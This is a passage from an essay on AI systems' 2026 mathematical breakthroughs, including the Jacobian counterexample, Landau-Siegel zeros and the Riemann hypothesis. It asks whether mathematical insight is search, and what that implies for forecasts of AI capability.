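The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. At each point, a quantity called the Jacobian measures how much the rule stretches or squeezes the surroundings. If the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, two points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture is that no two points do, however far apart they start. With one variable this is obvious, because the graph of a rule with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line that never takes the same value twice.

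In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample with three variables. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet the rule sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

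Terence Tao (2026) explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why the formula looks like a miracle. For a formula of this size, 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian have to cancel out, but there are only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 in each of the three lines. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a formula.

But a search doesn't have to cover every formula. In the finished formula, if x doubles, y halves and z shrinks to a quarter, then the first output shrinks to a quarter, the second halves and the third doubles. Only 26 of the 360 coefficients are compatible with this pattern. With the others set to zero, only 36 coefficients of the Jacobian have to cancel. That is still more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust, but a computer could search for a solution. The pattern is easy to spot once the formula is known, but choosing it beforehand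 would have been a large part of the work, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether Claude did so.

A geometric explanation came after the counterexample. Tao's version replaces ordinary three-dimensional space with an equivalent shape in five dimensions, where fewer of the cancellations look like coincidences. This better representation did not lead to the counterexample, which was found by searching, though the search must have been well directed.

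### Landau-Siegel zeros

On October 6 OpenAI released more than 700 papers, including one that proves that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) found "tremendous ideas" in the papers, but also terrible writing, failures to credit earlier work and some errors.

These zeros concern how evenly the primes are spread among remainders. About a quarter of all primes leave each of the remainders 1, 2, 3 and 4 when divided by 5, and the same even split should hold for other divisors. A Landau-Siegel zero would mean that, for some divisor, nearly all the primes over a long stretch left only half of the possible remainders. Numerical checks made this seem unlikely, but nobody had been able to rule it out. Andrew Granville, one of the mathematicians who had tried for decades, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*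 column that seeing the proof was "quite emotional".

The decisive step is to construct a nonzero whole number that cannot exist. *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument, which derives upper and lower limits on the number's size that contradict each other.

A much older proof, that the number e (about 2.718) is not a fraction, works in a similar way. It uses the fact that e is the sum of 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6, 1/24 and so on, where each denominator is the next factorial. If e were a fraction with denominator 7, multiplying it by 7!, which is 5,040, would give a whole number. Multiplying the first eight terms of the sum by 5,040 also gives a whole number, so the difference between the two results would be whole. But that difference is 5,040 times the remaining terms, or 1/8 + 1/72 + 1/720 and so on, which comes to about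 0.14. No whole number lies between 0 and 1, so e can't be a fraction with denominator 7, and the same reasoning excludes every other denominator.

Banks's version uses interpolation determinants, a tool from the study of numbers such as e and π. Each determinant is a number calculated from a square table of values. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau-Siegel zeros* (2026) cites another version, by Jacob Pescador, which uses a lemma in the style of Sergei Stepanov, who counted solutions of equations in finite number systems in the 1960s.

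The best evidence that the tools were old is the list of references in Kerr (2026), *A simpler proof that there are no Landau-Siegel zeros*. Apart from OpenAI's paper and Banks's, it contains only a textbook, a set of course notes and an article from 1981. The advance therefore came from applying a known tool in a new area. Specialists had the pieces for decades but did not see that a problem about L-functions (the functions whose zeros describe the primes) could become a problem about the size of a whole number.

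### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, OpenAI released a stronger result that also rules out Landau-Siegel zeros. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function, the simplest L-function, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that their real parts stay below some fixed limit less than 1.

The limit controls how much the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the estimate is wrong by at most roughly 10⁵⁰. If the limit were 0.9, for example, the error could be around 10⁹⁰, which is much larger but still tiny compared with the total. This is why Maksym Radziwiłł could say that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

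Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn and other number theorists worked through the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but that this one needed none. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques but had not seen how to connect them.

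This is another case of known tools applied in a new place, with more of them to combine. The experts had good reasons to think that only a new concept would solve the problem, but they were wrong. Their mistake is a reason for caution when judging from outside what a problem needs.

### A record of failed approaches

Finished proofs contain little trace of the approaches that failed, but Anthropic has published a record of them for an earlier result. In August, Claude (2026) proved in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that at least two-thirds of the zeros lie "on the line", meaning that their real part is exactly 1/2. The previous record was 5/12, a little under 42%. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November superseded this theorem, but the record is still evidence of how Claude reached it.

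That evidence is in Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs and no person edited. One copy of Claude, the coordinator, wrote instructions for other copies, read their reports and decided what to try next, while a person sent short prompts. Over 54 hours the coordinator launched 60 copies, which Claude later sorted by the purpose each had ended up serving. Although the paper is a self-report, it corrects the coordinator's summaries in places where the logs disagree with them.

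| Purpose | Copies launched |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Checking claims | 13 |
| Other results | 7 |
| Help with the paper, but not with its proof | 6 |
| The two core ideas | 2 |
| Writing and reviewing the literature | 2 |

This is a search among approaches, with a demanding test. Nearly every set of research instructions called for a control case, such as a function that resembles the zeta function but violates the Riemann hypothesis. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake.

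Wide search achieved little by itself, however. About ten days earlier, a separate effort with roughly 1,000 short-lived agents had produced 106 ideas that passed its own tests. The coordinator judged each one to be a known theorem, a restatement of the Riemann hypothesis, a finite numerical check or a near-tautology. Neither core idea came from that list, although some of those ideas may have prompted the change of view that followed.

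The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain kind of table computed from the primes never has a negative sign. A copy labelled R4 tried to build an object that would guarantee this, but instead found a related table with dozens of negative signs. This failure provided the useful clue, but the coordinator did nothing with it for about twelve hours. Then the person asked for more ideas, and the coordinator proposed using the negative signs. If each pair of zeros off the critical line produced one, counting the signs would give an upper bound on the number of such pairs.

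The copy that received this plan, E2, found that R4 had used the wrong table. The right one had no negative signs in E2's calculations, so E2 counted positive signs instead. Suppose there are 100 zeros, and the primes guarantee at least 75 positive signs. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive sign, as does each pair of zeros off the line. With p pairs off the line, there can be at most 100 − p positive signs, so p is at most 25 and at least 50 zeros are on the line.

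As in the tennis puzzle, the solution came from changing what to count. The coordinator first responded, "my prior is that it's wrong", and sent three other copies to look for the error. They found one gap, which they could repair.

The person next asked for two-thirds. The coordinator recommended a kind of calculation that another copy soon showed could not work. The copy assigned to the problem ran numerical experiments that contradicted part of its instructions, and found a different inequality with a five-line proof based on a theorem of John von Neumann's. Both times, the coordinator supplied much of the setup but recommended the wrong method, and the copy doing the work found the right one.

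This fits the proposal by Ormerod and colleagues that people stuck on the nine-dot problem look for new moves in their own failed attempts. What happened inside the decisive runs is less clear. The copy that found the inequality produced nothing for 91 minutes before its experiments. The record is therefore good evidence of search between approaches, and much weaker evidence about how a copy came up with an approach that nobody had suggested.

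The proof again relied on known results and methods. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery had obtained the same fraction by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and later mathematicians had shown that his calculation with primes didn't need the assumption. Two of them had asked what would follow if someone could remove it from the rest of his proof. Claude removed it using standard facts about matrices. Yet the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. A specialist can consider a new use of a known method a new idea, even if it introduces no new concept.

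### What a short proof shows

OpenAI's original proof about Landau-Siegel zeros is only nine pages. By early November Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, had a three-page version. A patient person could have carried out a calculation of that length at any time, which suggests that experts had lacked an approach for decades.

The argument convincingly rules out the idea that AI succeeded here only by working through more steps than a person could. But it doesn't rule out search, since a short proof can be very hard to find. If a proof has 40 steps and there are ten plausible moves at each, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to consider. As with the mutilated chessboard, a solver needs some way to recognise a promising setup early.

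Proofs also tend to get shorter after someone finds them. Barreto's three-page version came after a month of rewriting by several people, most of them with help from AI. Barreto was aiming for more elementary methods, and the shorter length was a by-product. Ben Green of Oxford used conversations with OpenAI's Astra model to obtain a version that Tao called particularly elegant, and he claimed no human originality for it. The shortening matters less than usual here because the first version was already short. Banks wrote out every step of the argument, which takes at least 17 pages in that form, still a modest length for a famous problem.

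Selection is a bigger difficulty, because laboratories and mathematicians rarely publish their failures. Suppose a company tries 2,000 open problems, and 5% of them have a short solution that everyone has missed. A system that could find all of these solutions and nothing else would produce 100 impressive short proofs, and readers who saw only those would overestimate how often it can find a new approach. Unpublished human failures matter too, since someone may have tried interpolation determinants on Landau-Siegel zeros years ago and given up one step too soon.

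Not every result of 2026 is short, either. On November 20, Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several checking programs. Lean code spells out details that an ordinary proof leaves to the reader, so its length is a poor guide to how long a readable version will be. But people cannot yet say what the proof's decisive step was. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well mathematicians had digested them, and put this one last.

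It is also unclear how to divide the credit for the proof. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog Persiflage, Calegari guessed that Alpöge's success came partly from skill in steering AI and partly from better models and more computing power. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to Move 37, a surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016. The comparison may turn out to be right, but the proof is harder to judge than Move 37, which spectators could see on the board.

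### Solving problems and choosing concepts

After OpenAI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) also reports grief and anger among mathematicians. Others replied that their subject had never been only about proving theorems.

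In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes two views of progress. In the "checklist model", mathematics advances by solving problems that people have listed. In the "generative encounter model", mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes and experience. On this second view, solving the listed problems would not settle which concepts to form or which questions to ask.

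Calegari illustrates this view with the Langlands program, a broad set of conjectures that link number theory to other fields. OpenAI's papers hardly touched the program's central questions, and he argues that even answering all of them would no more have "solved number theory" than the periodic table solved chemistry. Noam Brown of OpenAI similarly conceded that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge.

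Another version values understanding above proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) describes proofs as a stand-in for understanding, which worked while nobody could produce a proof without understanding it. He wants universities to give credit for original explanations of why a result holds. The mathematician David Bessis, quoted in The Spectator Australia, blames his own profession for giving the public a "bogus idea of math".

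The Spectator article also raises the worry that once a machine has proved something, nobody will bother to find a more illuminating proof. The Landau-Siegel result suggests otherwise so far, since people began simplifying the proof within weeks. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited people to use AI to explore the new arguments through the tenth discriminant problem, which is whether a list of nine special number systems has a tenth member. Mathematicians settled that problem long ago, so the aim was to understand the method.

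The natural reply to Kasirzadeh and Calegari is that the short proofs already contain conceptual work. Turning a question about zeros into one about the size of a whole number changes what the problem is about, as does counting positive signs instead of negative ones. If representational change is what matters, AI systems achieved it in 2026 on problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve.

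That reply is right about representations but doesn't quite answer the point about concepts. Grossmann could suggest curvature to Einstein because Bernhard Riemann had developed the idea half a century earlier, when he wasn't trying to prove a theory of gravity. The three October and July results and Claude's work in August all reuse concepts that people had already formed, and none of them contains a new concept of that kind. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which builds on Stepanov's old method among other things, may contain one, but it will take time to find out.

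The lack of new concepts may partly reflect what the laboratories asked for. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but no program can confirm that a definition is fruitful or a question is worth asking, so it is much harder to train a system to produce good definitions or questions. The lack is therefore weak evidence that current systems cannot form new concepts. In Anthropic's record, the coordinator did invent questions, such as how many negative signs the table has. It asked them to make progress on a problem that Riemann posed in 1859, and the most useful one turned out to be posed the wrong way round.

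## What the answer changes in capability forecasts

Anyone who forecasts AI capabilities takes a view, knowingly or not, on whether insight is more than search. If insight needs a mechanism that current systems lack, some problems will stay out of reach however much computation companies use. Progress will then stall until someone invents the mechanism, and trend lines can't predict when that will happen. If insight is search, including search over encodings, progress should follow the amount of computation, the quality of the model's proposals and the reliability of the verifier, all of which forecasters can at least try to measure.

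A system's failures don't easily reveal which view is right. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a million attempts will almost certainly all fail, just as they would if the model lacked something essential.

A stall isn't decisive either. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A the amounts spent on human and robot pickers, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then:

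λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, a robot can reach 60 of them, and every $1,000 spent on the robot halves the number of reachable apples left. After $5,000, fewer than two reachable apples remain, along with the 40 it can't reach, and further spending achieves almost nothing. A better model is like a robot that can reach higher, so the picking starts again. Cunningham and Shetty expect each new model to bring a burst of progress and then a stall, though total progress may look smooth because new models come out so often.

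Each model should stall even if insight is only search. A kind of problem that stays unsolved through several generations of models and much larger budgets would therefore be better evidence for a missing mechanism than a single model stalling.

In *Terence Tao*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel from early 2026, Tao described a stall in AI's progress on Paul Erdős's problems. AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100, nearly all of them with almost no earlier literature. Then AI stopped producing solutions on its own, although Tao knew of three separate attempts to run models on the whole list. He guessed that the next big advance in the models would solve a few more problems. The proofs of the summer and autumn went well beyond that. This is evidence against the view that the models lacked a necessary mechanism, but it is not conclusive, because outsiders know too little about how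 the laboratories built their newest models to rule out that an invention ended the stall.

### A prediction from early 2025

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked for counterexamples. He had heard a rumour that a language model had helped a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work by suggesting what was going wrong and how to change the setup. The change reportedly worked, and the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online.

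Demski thought that models might well have such insights, because they can combine scattered facts into a conclusion that no text states. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris.

The first examples people offered were weak. FunSearch had found a record-sized solution to a problem in combinatorics, but only by generating millions of programs inside a larger search system. A mathematics paper credited language models with a more elegant proof of one result, but the researchers had already proved the result themselves and had picked the good proof out of many bad ones. Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose.

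Language models have since met that standard many times. Besides the autumn proofs, an internal OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a major question in geometry. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, using 64 copies of itself, proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour.

An earlier, less famous proof is more informative about representation. A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues asked a question about primitive sets of very large numbers. The mathematician Jared Lichtman had worked on it for years before GPT-5.4 Pro proved the answer. Work on the subject since 1935 had always moved from analysis to probability, which seemed natural, and Lichtman was surprised that the model's proof did not. This looks like relaxing a constraint, as in the matchstick sums, although we can't tell from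 the proof whether the model tried the usual move first or just had no strong habit of making it.

Wyeth's sentence may have been nearly right as a description of the record up to early 2025, but it was wrong as a guide to what language models could do. He changed his forecast in 2026, after losing a bet that the length of the tasks models can complete would level off before eight hours. He then thought very short timelines were more likely than not.

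Even in 2025, some people in the discussion thought that the claim that models had produced no insights was the wrong one to test, because random guessing will eventually produce an insight too. They proposed the sharper test of whether anyone can get a model to produce and recognise scientific insights by itself, at least as often as human scientists do.

There is a little evidence on the rate of discovery in mathematics. METR's *Q* (2026), an August survey of discovery rates by a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, includes a list of 100 open problems kept by Ben Green. Mathematicians settled 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, AI helped to settle one more and half of another, which is close to the earlier human rate. These numbers are tiny, and they predate OpenAI's October papers. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University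 of Toronto who has often been sceptical of AI, had bet at odds of 3 to 1 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, unaided and at a comparable cost. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), by February 2026 he expected to lose the bet.

Solving problems at the human rate is only part of the sharper test, because people chose the problems. METR points out that even a very general prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing a problem, training the model and checking the answer. There is also much less evidence outside mathematics. Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that the number of new papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, while output in other large fields had grown only a little faster than before. Paper counts are a poor measure of insights, but a large increase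 in insights would probably have had some visible effect on them.

Language models can therefore have insights, at least if a new route to a proof counts as one. They may still fall short of scientists at finding the right questions and at having insights that no program can check.

*A Bear Case*, another set of predictions from 2025, predicted similar limits. Reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to verify, and longer reasoning probably wouldn't "solve" mathematics. The second prediction now looks far too pessimistic. The first is still open, and it is more about verifiers than about any faculty the models lack.

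### Two ideas that only work together

Some discoveries need more than one change of representation. Suppose a problem needs two new ideas, and a model finds each of them once in 10,000 tries. If only the two together earn any credit, a try succeeds once in 10,000 × 10,000 cases, so the expected number of tries is 100 million. If the model can identify the first idea as progress before finding the second, it needs about 10,000 tries for each, or 20,000 in all.

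| Chance of hitting each idea | Cost if only both earn credit | Cost if the first can be recognised alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 million tries | 20,000 tries |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million tries | 2,000 tries |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 tries | 200 tries |

Better proposals help in both cases, but much more when the first idea has no benefit on its own. Making each idea ten times as likely reduces the search needed a hundredfold in the middle column and tenfold in the last.

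Recognition doesn't have to be perfect to shorten the search. Suppose the test for the first idea also accepts one wrong idea in a hundred. The model will then find about a hundred false leads for each real one, and it has to work on all of them. The expected number of tries rises from 20,000 to somewhat over a million, which is still far below 100 million.

The cost of the recent results gives a rough idea of which column describes them. In the summer OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that the company put the cost of each at under $2,000. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $2,000 buys 200 million tokens. That allows 10,000 tokens for each of 20,000 tries, enough to work out an idea in some detail, but only two tokens for each of 100 million tries. So if these problems needed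 two rare ideas, the model either recognised the first one or proposed such ideas much more often than once in 10,000 tries.

Willison also noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems had used up $2,000 without being solved. If 49 problems failed for each success, the real cost per solution would be $100,000. That would still pay for only 100 tokens per try over 100 million tries, so the conclusion holds even if there were many unreported failures.

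### Which fields should move first

If recognising a partial solution matters this much, AI should advance first in fields where intermediate steps can be checked. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) makes the related point that models trained to match human judgement rarely exceed it, while models trained against the real world can extend what people know.

Software security fits the prediction well. A model attacking a program can first find an input that crashes it, then show that the crash gives control over the computer's memory, and finally build a working attack. It can test each stage by running the program. METR found that reports of vulnerabilities had risen steeply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But many of the new finds in other software are minor. For cURL, a tool for transferring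 data, 22 of the 36 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had the lowest severity rating.

METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to optimise programs, even though every change gets an immediate score, such as running time, which should have made optimisation one of the first fields to speed up. In one of these efforts, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people and AI agents have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Cunningham and Shetty note that Muon, a training method people developed for the contest, saved 21%, while two of the improvements credited to AI saved about 1% each. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) rated none of the first four AI contributions as deep, but called this weak evidence because there were only four and nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded them.

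A probable reason is that a score is useful only if the steps toward a better representation raise it. When many people have worked on a program for years, they have usually already made the changes that raise the score immediately. The remaining large gains may begin with changes that make the program slower or take months to develop before anyone can time them.

One of METR's seven flat series has since dropped sharply. It tracks the best proved upper limit on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Between 2010 and 2024 mathematicians lowered this limit by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large, though the field had shown no sign of acceleration in August. In November the company added a proof that no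 method can have a lower exponent, as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

Mathematics as a whole also fits the prediction poorly. A proof checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it brings the main theorem any closer. Tao told Patel that AI tools were very bad at creating partial progress, and that mathematicians had no way to evaluate it as they evaluate a complete solution. The models that then produced the autumn's proofs may have learned to judge for themselves which intermediate results are promising, or their proposals may have improved so much that they needed less judging. Spending is another possible explanation. METR suggests that vulnerability discovery may have grown fastest partly because people have spent so much on it, and the same could be true of mathematics.

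In the natural sciences, a correct first step can make predictions less accurate. Tao's example is Copernicus, whose theory put the sun at the centre but kept circular orbits. It predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's system, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. The sun-centred theory became the more accurate one only when Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. A search that scored theories by accuracy alone would have dropped Copernicus's theory before reaching Kepler's. Copernicus's theory was much simpler than Ptolemy's, so a judge who also valued simplicity could have kept it.

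That judge would sometimes be wrong. Kepler found his third law by fitting a curve to six planets. Johann Bode later fitted a simple pattern to the same planets' distances from the sun, and it correctly predicted the distances of Uranus and the asteroid Ceres. Then astronomers found Neptune, far from where the pattern put it. Both men fitted patterns to much the same data, and it took new observations to show which had found a law. Tao thinks AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so checking them is now the bottleneck. If so, scientific progress will depend at least as much on the speed of experiments as on the models.

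### What current forecasts assume

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern treats insight as a background search. The proposed program repeatedly picks two ideas at random from a store and prompts a model to find a deep connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and the program adds the best results to the store. Nearly all pairs produce nothing useful, so Gwern guesses that the program could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run.

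Gwern argues that the program needs to try only pairs, because a useful pair becomes a single item that can pair with a third idea. With 10,000 ideas in the store, there are about 50 million pairs but 167 billion sets of three. If one pair within a valuable set of three looks interesting by itself, the program can find the set after about 50 million tries for the pair and 10,000 more for the third idea. If no pair does, as in hidden parity, Gwern thinks the combination may be too rare to be worth looking for.

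The scheme's weak point is the second model, because everything depends on its scores. In Anthropic's account of its work on the zeta function, the agents in the first, broad search approved many ideas that turned out not to be directly useful. Gwern, writing when language models had yet to produce a major breakthrough, suspected that one reason was their frozen weights, which keep them from learning as they work. The copies of Claude in Anthropic's account shared their results with one another as text, which seems to have been enough for that problem.

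In June, Demis Hassabis predicted that artificial general intelligence was three to five years away, and by October he had shortened this to two to three years, according to the Chinese-language report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). His earliest date became about eight months earlier, in late 2028, and his latest about 20 months earlier, in late 2029. In April he had named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which suggests that he expected existing methods to achieve a lot with more of it.

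Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that he proposes the Einstein test for it. His forecast therefore implies that within three years AI will be able to make changes of representation as large as general relativity, whether by search or by a method nobody has invented yet.

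Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gives an earlier date for a less demanding standard. Digg reported that in November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. By this he means roughly an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. A typical person can't solve the nine-dot problem in ten minutes or derive general relativity, so Legg could be right even if the largest changes of representation require something new. Forecasters who seem to disagree about when "AGI" will arrive may actually disagree about whether its definition includes rare insights.

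Google DeepMind's progress gives neither view much support. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its research, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lack of a speed-up could mean that the bottleneck is choosing what to try rather than writing code. But a shortage of computing power for experiments would have the same effect, and the company credited its latest above-trend model to more computation and investment. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

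*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), measured the choice of experiments directly. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, and the same coding agent carried them out each time. Claude used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 experts, and this efficiency had been doubling about every three months.

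Choosing experiments well amounts to making better proposals, so the result matters a lot if insight is search. If the doubling continued for a year and applied equally to new ideas, a hit rate of one in 10,000 would become one in 625, and finding two ideas that only work together would take about 390,000 tries instead of 100 million. Both assumptions are bold, because the trend is less than a year old and the researchers chose the tasks, so a model could score very well without changing the question.

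### Sudden gains and early warning

By the same arithmetic, steady improvement can lead to sudden success. Suppose a company can make two million tries at a problem that needs two ideas at once. If each try has a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting each idea, the company has about a 2% chance of solving the problem. If the next model is ten times as likely to hit each idea, the chance rises to 86%. Someone watching only this problem would see years of failure and then a solution.

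Averages are easier to forecast than individual abilities. If a thousand problems need different amounts of luck and skill, each may go from unsolved to solved in one jump while the number solved rises smoothly. A forecaster can then predict fairly well how many problems AI will solve next year, but not which ones. Such a forecast is of little use to someone worried about one particular ability, such as designing a dangerous virus.

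A reply to Demski's question describes another way progress can look more sudden than it is. In this account, human mathematical insight often resembles brute-force search: people think of five vague generalisations, reject four, and pick up a useful trick when the fifth fails too. A model might take over more and more of this work. If people credit each insight entirely to the human partner until the model can do everything alone, the ability will seem to arrive all at once.

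More sampling could provide some warning, because 10,000 attempts will almost always reveal a success rate of one in 1,000 that ten attempts would usually miss. Partial scores can also help if evaluators know which steps lead to the solution.

Measurements inside the network could in principle give an earlier warning. But the most precise ones for modular addition required knowing the finished mechanism, and nobody can know that for an ability that doesn't exist yet. There may also be nothing to measure. If two ideas are rewarded only when used together, reinforcement learning provides no signal to strengthen either one before the first complete success.
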